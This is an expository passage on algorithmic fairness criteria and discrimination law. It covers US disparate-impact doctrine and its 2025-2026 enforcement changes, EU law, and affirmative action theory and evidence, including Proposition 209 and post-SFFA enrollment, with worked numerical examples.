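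| | All applicants, group 1 | All applicants, group 2 | Matched, group 1 | Matched, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 93% | 47% | 78% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 9% | 27% | 27% |
| Precision | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The lender passes both criteria on the matched pairs. The impossibility proofs don't apply because matching has removed the difference in base rates. This depends on the features being good enough that the matched groups repay at the same rate. If only 60% of group 2's upper band repaid, the matched base rates would be 45% and 40%, and the conflict would return.

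Matching discards 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants here, including three-quarters of group 1's upper band, so the result may be weak evidence about them. A larger problem is deciding whether to match on income. Matching on income pairs the underpaid applicant with someone in group 1 who also earns $35,000, while matching on earning power pairs her with someone who earns $45,000. Choosing between them requires a theory of what caused the difference in pay, so matched pairs don't avoid the disputes over causal diagrams.

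### Whether race and sex can vary alone

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenge the idea behind all these criteria. A causal diagram treats sex as a variable that an analyst can change while the other causal mechanisms stay the same. They argue that sex, as a social category, is partly made up of its supposed effects, since being a woman in a given society includes doing certain kinds of work and facing certain expectations and treatment. On this view, an arrow from sex to choice of department would be a mistake, because it presents part of the category as one of its consequences.

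If sex is a social category made up of other features, the question "what if she had been a man?" has no definite answer until someone decides which features are part of being a woman and which are separate from it. Making that decision already involves much of the moral argument. Matching has a similar problem. An auditor who matches men and women on everything that makes up the social category has no difference in sex left to study.

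Naftali Weinberger answers part of this objection in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022). Experiments on racial discrimination usually change a signal of race, such as the name on an application, rather than race itself, and test whether the decision maker responds. The experiment with applications for a laboratory manager job, described earlier, did the same with gender, so nobody had to imagine how the applicant's life would have gone as a man.

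This reply is convincing for prejudice in a decision maker, though it still requires some judgment, since a name can also suggest class or age. It doesn't defend full counterfactual fairness, because the underpaid applicant's complaint is about how her income would have differed, and changing the name on her form leaves her income at $35,000. A model that doesn't use names or sex as inputs also passes a signal test automatically, as one did in Verma and Rubin's test with twins.

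So the objection is most damaging to the broadest causal questions. An analyst can still estimate how much less employers pay group 2 for the same work, but it is much less clear what it would mean to recalculate a person's whole life.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

American employment law has separate rules for causes and for outcomes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that openly uses one of these categories can break the rule without any hostility, as in *Manhart*. If the employer hides its reason, the claimant has to prove a motive.

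*Griggs* added disparate impact, which covers neutral practices with unequal effects, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
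3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

The first step usually compares selection rates, which requires no labels. The second step tends to use labels, when the employer compares test scores with later job performance. An employer that hired exactly the people who would do the job well could fail a test of selection rates, as the perfect lender does, and then defend itself successfully.

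The first step also contains a causal requirement. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite, while most other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that produced the difference. Congress later overrode the part of the decision about who must prove business necessity, but it kept this requirement.

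### Ricci v. DeStefano

The two rules can conflict. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion. On the test for lieutenant, the pass rates were 58% for white candidates (25 of 43), 32% for Black candidates (6 of 19) and 20% for Hispanic candidates (3 of 15). These rates failed the four-fifths rule. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued.

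The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in 2009, five to four. It held that the city had committed disparate treatment by discarding the results because of the race of those who had passed. Fear of a lawsuit could excuse this only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost. The gap in pass rates wasn't enough, because the exam appeared to be related to the job and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative.

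The Court left employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. For a hiring model, comparing selection rates during development is therefore easier to defend than overriding the model once applicants have their scores.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, regarding even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This seems to conflict with its own account of the third step. Suppose an employer has two models that are equally accurate and cost the same, but one has a much smaller gap. A claimant can present the employer's refusal of that model as evidence of intent, but if the employer chooses it to narrow the gap, members of the other group may have a claim.

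### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction, but motive matters less. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground, and the claimant doesn't have to prove hostility or intent. Accurate statistics don't justify such treatment either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Indirect discrimination, described earlier, is the counterpart of disparate impact.

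| | What the claimant shows | Must there be a motive? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Worse treatment because of group | Yes, unless the employer openly uses the group | Very narrow, and never available for race |
| US disparate impact | A specific practice causes a gap | No under *Griggs* | Job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| EU direct discrimination | Less favourable treatment on a protected ground | No | Mostly limited to exceptions written into the law |
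| EU indirect discrimination | A neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage | No | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |

The reason for a decision can determine which kind of claim applies. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at 1.7 metres elsewhere, saying it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin. If it had not, the practice could still be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it.

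### US enforcement in December 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the outcome-based half of its discrimination law. President Trump began this on April 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told every agency to give its enforcement low priority. He gave the agencies responsible for employment, credit and housing 45 days to review their pending cases. He also asked the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override state disparate-impact rules.

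In the order, Trump describes disparate-impact liability as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That overstates the law, because an employer can justify its practice at the second step and *Wards Cove* requires more than a raw imbalance. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, also accuses the president of misunderstanding the law.

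*The EEOC's Identity Crisis* (Stemler and Prenkert, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints and stopped reimbursing state and local agencies for handling them. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

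The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026 goes further by reinterpreting Title VII itself. The Office argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits, as New Haven did. It concludes that a gap in outcomes should lead to liability only where it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, which would turn a test of outcomes into a way of detecting motives. Under its reading, business necessity requires only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The Justice Department lists aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal background checks among the tools that employers could then use without fear of being held liable simply because outcomes differ.

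*Ricci* supports the worry about incentives, but the rest of the argument is weaker. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent does not excuse a practice, and it ruled against an employer that the lower courts had cleared of discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which is plausible but was not the Court's stated ground. Two of the Office's main authorities, a 2015 housing case and *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), concern other laws. *Callais* limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court might extend that reasoning to employment but has not yet done so.

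Other changes followed the opinion. In July 2026 OPM, the federal government's personnel office, revised its hiring regulations to remove references to the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. That month the EEOC (2026) proposed ending its reporting requirements for employers. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

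The Uniform Guidelines are close to withdrawal. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review gave a projected effective date of January 2027 and noted that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the four-fifths rule seems to still be in effect.

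None of this repeals the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state-law claims remain available. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, from a law firm that advises employers, says the opinion doesn't bind federal courts. It also reports a warning from former agency leaders that employers who rely on the opinion may still be sued. New York City's law on automated hiring tools still requires employers to publish the ratios of their selection rates.

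Selection-rate tests therefore still have a legal use, but applicants, states and cities must now do most of the enforcement. A rejected applicant seldom knows how an employer treated everyone else, so she will often have to sue before she can compare the rates. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination, so employers have a reason to keep checking their selection rates whichever reading of Title VII the courts adopt.

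## Affirmative action and unequal qualification

Anti-discrimination rules forbid employers and colleges from putting a group at a disadvantage. Affirmative action goes further and includes any measure a decision maker adopts to increase a disadvantaged group's share of jobs or college places. Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, traces the American policy to a 1961 order in which President Kennedy called for "affirmative action" to ensure that employers treated people without regard to race. The phrase now also covers policies that take race into account.

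Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, whatever the purpose of the policy that produces them, so a college can satisfy it without affirmative action, for example by filling its places by lottery. A college can also practice affirmative action for decades and still have very unequal selection rates.

### Six ways to fill 300 places

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a college with 300 places. The college sorts the applicants into five bands by exam score. Within each band, applicants from the two groups are equally likely to graduate if admitted.

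| Exam band | Group 1 | Group 2 | Would graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200 | 50 | 90% |
| Second | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Third | 120 | 40 | 70% |
| Fourth | 200 | 100 | 60% |
| Fifth | 400 | 790 | 30% |

The base rates are 57% and 39%. Without affirmative action, the college admits all 250 applicants in the top band and holds a lottery for the other 50 places among the 100 applicants in the second. It could instead use one of these policies:

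- Outreach: it recruits 400 more applicants from group 2, of whom 20 turn out to be in the top band and 380 in the fifth, and then selects as before.
- A tie-breaker: it prefers group 2 among applicants in the same band when places run short.
- A plus factor: it moves every member of group 2 up one band.
- A lower threshold: it admits everyone in group 2's top three bands and gives the remaining places to group 1.
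- A quota: it reserves 150 places for group 2.

| Policy | Admitted, group 1 | Admitted, group 2 | Selection rates | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No affirmative action | 240 | 60 | 24% and 6% | 265 |
| Outreach | 224 | 76 | 22% and 5% | 267 |
| Tie-breaker | 230 | 70 | 23% and 7% | 265 |
| Plus factor | 220 | 80 | 22% and 8% | 264 |
| Lower threshold | 190 | 110 | 19% and 11% | 260 |
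| Quota of 150 | 150 | 150 | 15% and 15% | 248 |

Only the quota equalizes selection rates, and only because the college set it at group 2's share of the applicants. A quota of 100 would leave rates of 20% and 10%. Outreach increases the number of group 2 members admitted but lowers the group's selection rate, because most of the new applicants are rejected. Four of group 2's original applicants also lose their places because of the outreach.

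Because the number of places is fixed, the other policies help members of group 2 only at the expense of members of group 1. Fewer members of group 1 lose a place than might think they did. Under the plus factor, the college rejects 780 of them, but only 20 would have had a place without it. Under the quota, it rejects 850, of whom 90 would have had a place without the quota.

Scarcity also makes it possible to equalize selection rates without making prediction errors about those admitted. In the lending example, even a lender with perfect foresight had to make mistakes to equalize selection rates. Here about 950 applicants would graduate and there are only 300 places, so a college with perfect foresight could admit 150 from each group, all of whom would graduate. It would still violate equal opportunity, since it would admit 26% of group 1's future graduates and 39% of group 2's, and the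 dispute would be about which capable applicants should get the places.

On a single score, moving group 2 up one band has the same effect as lowering its cutoff by one band, so a fixed bonus is equivalent to a lower threshold. The University of California, Berkeley, used separate thresholds in the 1990s. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) reports that one set of Berkeley's rules guaranteed admission to applicants with 7,150 out of 8,000 points on an index of grades and test scores, while Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants needed 6,500. Staff read the applications of people who fell somewhat short of these thresholds.

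The Supreme Court treated different methods of affirmative action differently. It struck down racial quotas in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978) and automatic points for minority applicants in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), but in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003) it let a law school weigh race as one factor in judging each applicant individually.

### Compensation, social benefit and integration

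Judith Jarvis Thomson's article *Preferential Hiring* (1973) defends affirmative action as compensation. She concentrates on equally qualified candidates, so her argument directly supports preference only as a tie-breaker. She notes that when two applicants for a government job have the same test score, people accept that the government may choose a veteran instead of tossing a coin, because the community owes veterans something. Thomson thinks the community also owes something to Black people and women, whom it long denied full membership. She grants that the other candidate has a right to an equal chance at a public job, but argues that the debt can override that right.

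In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin justifies affirmative action by its future benefits. He compares two rejected law school applicants: Heman Sweatt, whom Texas excluded because he was Black, and Marco DeFunis, a white man whom the University of Washington turned down while admitting minority applicants with lower scores. Dworkin holds that neither had a right to a place, but that each had a right to "treatment as an equal", meaning that the school had to give his interests the same weight as anyone else's when it chose its policy. In his view, Texas violated that right because its policy rested on contempt for Black people, while Washington respected it if it reasonably expected the community to gain more from additional minority lawyers than the rejected applicants lost. One such gain is a diverse student body, which became the only justification that American courts accepted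 for racial preferences in admissions.

Elizabeth Anderson finds both approaches incomplete. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) she argues that segregation sustains racial inequality because people get jobs, information and trust through others they know. It also harms democracy, since leaders who have lived apart from a group understand it poorly and don't have to answer to it. On her account, a college admits more Black students to break down segregation, and those students help with that work rather than receive compensation they are owed.

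### Merit, misplaced burdens and stigma

Many critics of affirmative action object that places should go to the best-qualified applicants. Dworkin replied in *Why Bakke Has No Case* (1977) that merit is whatever enables someone to serve the purpose of the job or the school. Quick hands count as merit in a surgeon because they help patients, and if being Black enables a doctor to do some medical work better, it counts for the same reason. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that exam scores create a right to a place. But it makes the case for affirmative action depend on facts, such as whether the additional doctors serve patients whom others neglect. Those benefits also have to outweigh the costs, which in the example include 17 fewer graduates at a college with the quota.

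Another objection is that affirmative action helps and burdens the wrong individuals. Robert Simon argued against Thomson in 1974 that preferential hiring benefits the most successful members of a wronged group, who may have suffered least, and makes individual applicants bear the burden for what the whole community did. None of the policies in the example helps the 790 people in group 2's lowest band.

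Thomson had partly anticipated this. She thought that even Black people and women who had not been rejected themselves had less confidence and self-respect because of how other Black people and women were treated. She also thought that white male applicants, though mostly innocent, had benefited from the wrongs, if only by facing less competition and never doubting that they belonged. This reply is weakest for Asian American applicants, whose families may have suffered discrimination themselves. Bleemer found that the minority students who left Berkeley and UCLA after California ended affirmative action came from much poorer families than the students who replaced them, so the policy at those two universities had not simply favored one privileged group over another.

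The third complaint concerns stigma. Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas, who is Black, wrote in 1995 that racial preferences "stamp minorities with a badge of inferiority". This worry also has a statistical version. Without affirmative action, 88% of the admitted students in both groups would graduate. Under the lower threshold, the figures are 90% for group 1 and 81% for group 2, which violates predictive parity. If the same abilities mattered at work, an employer who knew the policy but not the students' grades would have a reason to prefer graduates from group 1. This would hurt even the 50 members of group 2 in the top band. Anderson answers that the stereotypes are older than the policy, and that keeping a group out of elite institutions also reinforces them.

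Evidence on stigma is thin, and some of it measures stigma only indirectly, through enrollment. Richard Sander, a law professor at UCLA and a critic of affirmative action, reports with Kate Antonovics that minority applicants admitted to the University of California became more likely to enroll after the state ended preferences. He thinks they were eager to attend a university where nobody would see them as beneficiaries of preferences. The Civil Rights Project's *Fact Check and Research Synthesis* (2020) disputes this, citing studies that found the opposite and noting that the university had cut its fees while its competitors raised theirs.

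### How large a gap each argument supports

None of the three arguments leads directly to equal selection rates. The compensation argument depends on what the community owes. Equal rates might restore what would have happened without past wrongs if those wrongs explain the whole difference in qualifications, but if they explain only part of it, a smaller gap in rates is appropriate. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a similar view of equal opportunity, in which a decision maker should discount differences that result from past injustice. If injustice lowered each member of group 2 by one exam band, the plus factor corrects for it exactly, and selection rates of 22% and 8% remain.

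Dworkin's argument supports having as many minority lawyers as benefits the community, which might be more or fewer than demographic parity would produce. Anderson's argument concerns a group's share of influential positions, so the natural comparison is with its share of the population rather than its share of the applicants. If group 2 is half the population but only 500 of its members apply, compared with 1,000 from group 1, giving each group half of the 300 places means selecting 15% of group 1's applicants and 30% of group 2's, which demographic parity would forbid.

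A decision process fails Yeom and Tschantz's test for disparity amplification if the gap in its decisions exceeds the gap in the underlying trait, whichever group it favors. But they concede that when a decision maker is correcting historical wrongs, it may be fair to amplify some disparities that benefit an oppressed group. A college can sometimes pass the test by redefining the trait, but they acknowledge that this doesn't work for goals like adequate representation, because representation isn't a trait of individuals.

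In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) imagines a university that sets a lower cutoff in predicted grades for minority applicants. An auditor calls this biased because applicants with the same predicted grades can get different decisions. Kasy objects that the auditor has adopted the university's goal, high grades, as the standard of fairness. He argues that most fairness criteria likewise adopt a decision maker's goals, such as profit. He proposes judging a policy instead by how it changes people's welfare and the inequality between them, giving more weight to those who are worse off.

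The relevant quantity for each applicant is Y¹ − Y⁰, their welfare if admitted minus their welfare if refused. (Y here is not the true label.) If a place raises one applicant's future income by $10,000 a year and another's by $2,000, moving the place from the second to the first adds $8,000 a year, even if the second would get better grades. Kasy's criticism does not apply well to demographic parity, since a perfectly accurate lender can fail that criterion. His approach also gives race no special role, so if poor applicants of every race gain most from a place, it favors them. Its main difficulty is that nobody observes both Y¹ and Y⁰ for the same person, so someone has to estimate the effects of admission.

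### Preferences and the incentive to qualify

One possible effect is on whether people acquire qualifications at all. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modelled this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In their model, workers decide whether to pay the cost of becoming qualified, and employers see only an imperfect test result and the worker's group. A worker's reward for qualifying is

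value of the job × (chance of being hired if qualified − chance if unqualified)

The bracket is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so equalized odds gives both groups the same incentive.

In a simple version of the model with invented numbers, the cost of qualifying is spread evenly across workers, from nothing to the full value of the job, and both groups face the same costs. Of qualified workers, 40% get a clear pass and 60% an unclear result. Of unqualified workers, 70% get a clear fail and 30% an unclear result. The employer hires people with unclear results only if it expects at least 70% of them to be qualified.

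Suppose the employer believes that 70% of group 1 is qualified. Then 82% of the group's unclear results belong to qualified workers, so the employer hires everyone with an unclear result. A qualified worker is therefore certain of a job, while an unqualified one has a 30% chance. This 70-point difference makes it worthwhile for 70% of the group to qualify, which confirms the employer's belief.

If the employer believes that only 40% of group 2 is qualified, it expects 57% of that group's unclear results to come from qualified workers and rejects every worker with an unclear result. Qualified workers in the group then have a 40% chance of a job, and unqualified workers have none. With those chances, 40% of the group becomes qualified, so the employer's belief is again correct. The two groups began with identical abilities but now have different base rates, and accurate records are consistent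 with the stereotype.

The employer hires 79% of group 1 and 16% of group 2. If the government now requires equal rates and group 2 is 10% of the workforce, the employer loses less by hiring more of group 2 than by turning away qualified members of group 1. Hiring everyone in group 2 with a clear pass or an unclear result would raise the group's rate to only 58%, so the employer must also hire half of those who clearly failed to reach 79%. An unqualified member of group 2 now has a 65% chance of a job, so qualifying raises the chance of being hired by 35 percentage points instead of 40. As fewer people qualify, the employer has to hire more who fail, until only 30% of the group is qualified. Coate and Loury call such an outcome "patronizing", and the government could never lift the requirement without hiring rates diverging again.

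A different preference has the opposite effect. If the government requires only that the employer give group 2 the same benefit of the doubt on unclear results, the incentive rises to 70 points. In the next generation, 70% of group 2 qualifies, and the employer hires 79% of both groups and no longer has a reason to treat them differently. The policy can then end, although the employer loses money on some early hires.

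Both outcomes have equal hiring rates across groups, so both satisfy demographic parity. Only the patronizing outcome violates equalized odds, because the employer hires 30% of the unqualified workers in group 1 and 70% of those in group 2. Christopher Jung and colleagues reach a related result in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020), which models people deciding whether to commit crimes. In their model, equalizing both error rates across groups is consistent with minimizing crime, but other common fairness criteria are not.

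Sampath Kannan, Aaron Roth and Juba Ziani extend the analysis past admission in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (2019). In their model, a college admits students based on a noisy exam and then gives them noisy grades. A rational employer uses grades, group membership and its knowledge of the college's policy to estimate each student's ability. The college may want equally able people from both groups to have the same chance of getting through college and into a job, or it may want the employer to have no reason to consider group.

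They prove that a college can achieve both goals if it reports no grades. It can admit so selectively that the employer will hire any graduate, so admission alone decides who gets a job. Under fairly mild conditions, the college can achieve neither goal once its grades carry any information. Because grades are imperfect, the employer still has a reason to combine them with what it knows about the student's group. Setting different admission thresholds for each group can shift the employer's estimates but can't make them match across groups at every grade. This makes the worry about stigma more precise, though the problem exists even without affirmative action if the groups' abilities differ.

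These models show what can happen, but not how often it does. Coate and Loury's conclusion depends on how accurate the test is, how large the groups are and how strictly the government enforces equal rates.

### California after Proposition 209

California's voters passed Proposition 209 in 1996, which ended racial preferences at the state's public universities starting with the class entering in 1998. Critics of affirmative action expected minority students to benefit because, under the "mismatch hypothesis", students admitted with weaker preparation than their classmates would do better at a less demanding university.

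Bleemer tested this with records on every Californian who applied to the University of California as a freshman from 1994 to 2002. He linked them to college records from across the country and to wages in California. He measured how outcomes changed for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants after the ban, and subtracted the change for white and Asian applicants from the same high schools with similar grades and test scores. This removes trends that affected everyone, such as rising competition for places.

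| Outcome for minority applicants | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at Berkeley, UCLA or San Diego | −7.6 percentage points |
| Bachelor's degree within six years, all applicants | Between −1.7 and +0.3 points (95% confidence interval) |
| Bachelor's degree, quarter with the weakest records | −4.3 points |
| Degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | −1.0 point |
| Graduate degree | −1.3 points |
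| Average yearly wages, ages 24 to 34 | −5% |

The mismatch hypothesis predicts gains, especially for the applicants with the weakest records, but those applicants had the largest losses. These estimates are averages over all minority applicants, including many who would have gone to the same college anyway, so the effects on those who changed college were probably larger. The fall in wages came from Hispanic applicants. Bleemer found no evidence that Black applicants earned less, and concludes that affirmative action did little to narrow the gap in mobility between Black and white people.

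The ban also discouraged applications. The university received about 250 fewer from Black students and 900 fewer from Hispanic students each year, and almost 80% of these missing applicants would probably have been admitted to at least one campus.

Bleemer estimated what white and Asian applicants stood to gain from admission by comparing those just above and just below Berkeley's cutoff before the ban. Those just below it went elsewhere and had similar degrees and wages to those just above it, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some benefit from admission. If the result is right, places at Berkeley mattered more to the minority students who lost them than to the students who took them, which is the kind of evidence Kasy asks for.

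The study compares minority applicants with white and Asian applicants, some of whom got places that minority applicants lost. Bleemer calculates that this could account for up to a fifth of the measured effects. The wage records also omit people who left California, worked for the federal government or were self-employed.

*Affirmative action and university fit* (2014), by Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports that minority graduation rates within the university rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and attributes 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. But a university's graduation rate also rises when it stops admitting the students least likely to graduate, even if nobody's chances improve. Bleemer avoids this problem by following applicants wherever they enrolled. The Civil Rights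 Project adds that he reproduced the earlier estimates and found that they faded once he controlled for more differences between students.

Sander's objections to Bleemer's 2020 draft appear in The College Fix's *UC study claims affirmative action ban hurt minorities, but won't release data*. He pointed out that by 2000 the university was enrolling more minority students than in 1997, and that the number earning science and engineering degrees later roughly tripled. These totals don't contradict Bleemer, who compares the results with what would have happened without the ban. The Civil Rights Project notes that minority students rose from 38% of the state's public high school graduates in 1995 to 45% in 2005. Their share of the university's freshmen from those schools fell from 20% to 15% when the ban began.

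His complaint about access is stronger. The university gave Bleemer, then its employee, student records that it had refused to give Sander, citing privacy law. At the time, its governing board was supporting a campaign to repeal the ban. The restricted access makes the results harder for critics to check, but none of this shows that they are wrong.

### College enrollment since 2023

On June 29, 2023, the Supreme Court extended California's rule to the whole country. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, it held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it relates to the applicant's character or to an ability they would bring to the college.

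*College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 12 million students who took College Board tests and finished high school between 2021 and 2024. High-achieving minority students who went to college were up to 10 percentage points less likely to enter a highly selective one in 2024 than in 2023. The estimated fall in the minority share of new students at these colleges, using states with earlier bans as a comparison, was 4 to 5 percentage points, or about 18%. The students moved to less selective colleges, as minority students in California had earlier.

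Snider compared more selective colleges with less selective ones and found that the Black share of new students at highly selective private colleges fell by 1.8 percentage points, a drop of nearly a third. This method may overstate the effect, because less selective colleges gained some of the students whom others lost. Snider also found that the share of students receiving Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students, fell by 1 point at highly selective private colleges, while Bloem's team found that the share from lower-income neighborhoods rose by 1 point at highly selective colleges. Both could be true, because neighborhood income is only a rough guide to family income.

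Some students displaced from the most selective colleges may have enrolled at state flagship universities instead. The Hechinger Report's *After affirmative action takeaways and puzzles from college admissions data* notes that first-year Black and Hispanic enrollment at these universities rose by 6% in 2024, although Black enrollment fell or stayed flat at 20 of the 50 flagships.

By autumn 2026, the trends at individual colleges had diverged. The table gives the Black share of first-year students. Most of the figures for Harvard, Yale and Princeton come from Muir (2026), *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises*, and several of the earlier ones come from Brookings' *The complex ramifications of Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The 2024 and 2026 figures for Amherst come from *Black First-Year Enrollments Are Up at Amherst College* (2026), and the Duke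 figures come from *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University* (2026), both in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education.

| College | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 18% | 14% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Yale | – | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| Princeton | 9% | – | 5% | 8.4% |
| Amherst | 11% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Duke | – | – | 7% | 5% |

*Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale* (Cane, 2026), citing The New York Times, gives a slightly higher figure for Princeton, 8.9%, and reports a small rise at Columbia to 13%. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026) reports in *Just Three Percent of Johns Hopkins University's First-Year Students Are Black* that the exact share there was 3.1%. The Asian American share at Harvard rose from 37% to 43.2% over the two years to 2026.

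Colleges calculate these percentages in different ways, and the figures for small classes vary more from year to year. In 2024 Harvard began leaving out students who don't state their race, which raises every group's percentage. Those students made up 9% of the 2026 class, so the reported 9.3% who are Black are about 8.5% of all new students. The drop since 2023 is therefore probably somewhat larger than it looks.

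None of these figures is a selection rate. A group's share of a class also depends on how many of its members apply and how many accept an offer, so the table can't show whether any college satisfies demographic parity. The Trump administration sued Harvard in February 2026 for records on individual applicants, which would make it possible to calculate selection rates. It will take longer to learn whether the displaced students do better or worse, since most who entered in 2024 won't graduate before 2028.

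### Positive action in the European Union

The term for these measures in European Union law is positive action. Member states are generally allowed, but not required, to adopt them. The EU's treaties permit "specific advantages" for the underrepresented sex in working life, and a directive from 2000 permits measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin, including in education.

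The Court of Justice has set the limits on affirmative action mainly in cases about women and jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995) it struck down a rule in Bremen that automatically gave the job to a woman over an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a less qualified candidate from the underrepresented sex if the difference in qualifications was not too great. The court has been more permissive about steps that come before a job. In *Badeck* (2000) it let the German state of Hesse reserve at least half of its training places for women in occupations where they were underrepresented.

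European employers can thus use outreach and a flexible tie-breaker, as in the admissions example, but not a lower threshold for the job itself. American colleges can no longer use race even as a tie-breaker. It is less settled how far the European rulings apply to race and to university places.

A 2022 EU directive gave large listed companies until June 30, 2026 to fill 40% of non-executive board seats, or 33% of all board seats, with members of the underrepresented sex. Companies that fall short must use sex as a tie-breaker between equally qualified candidates, favoring the underrepresented sex, with exceptions for individual cases.

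The effect of a tie-breaker depends on how finely the decision maker measures qualifications. In the admissions example, the tie-breaker gives group 2 only ten more places because the college treats each band as a different level of qualification. If the college regarded everyone in the top three bands as equally qualified, the tie-breaker would admit all 110 members of group 2 in those bands, the same number as the lower threshold admits.
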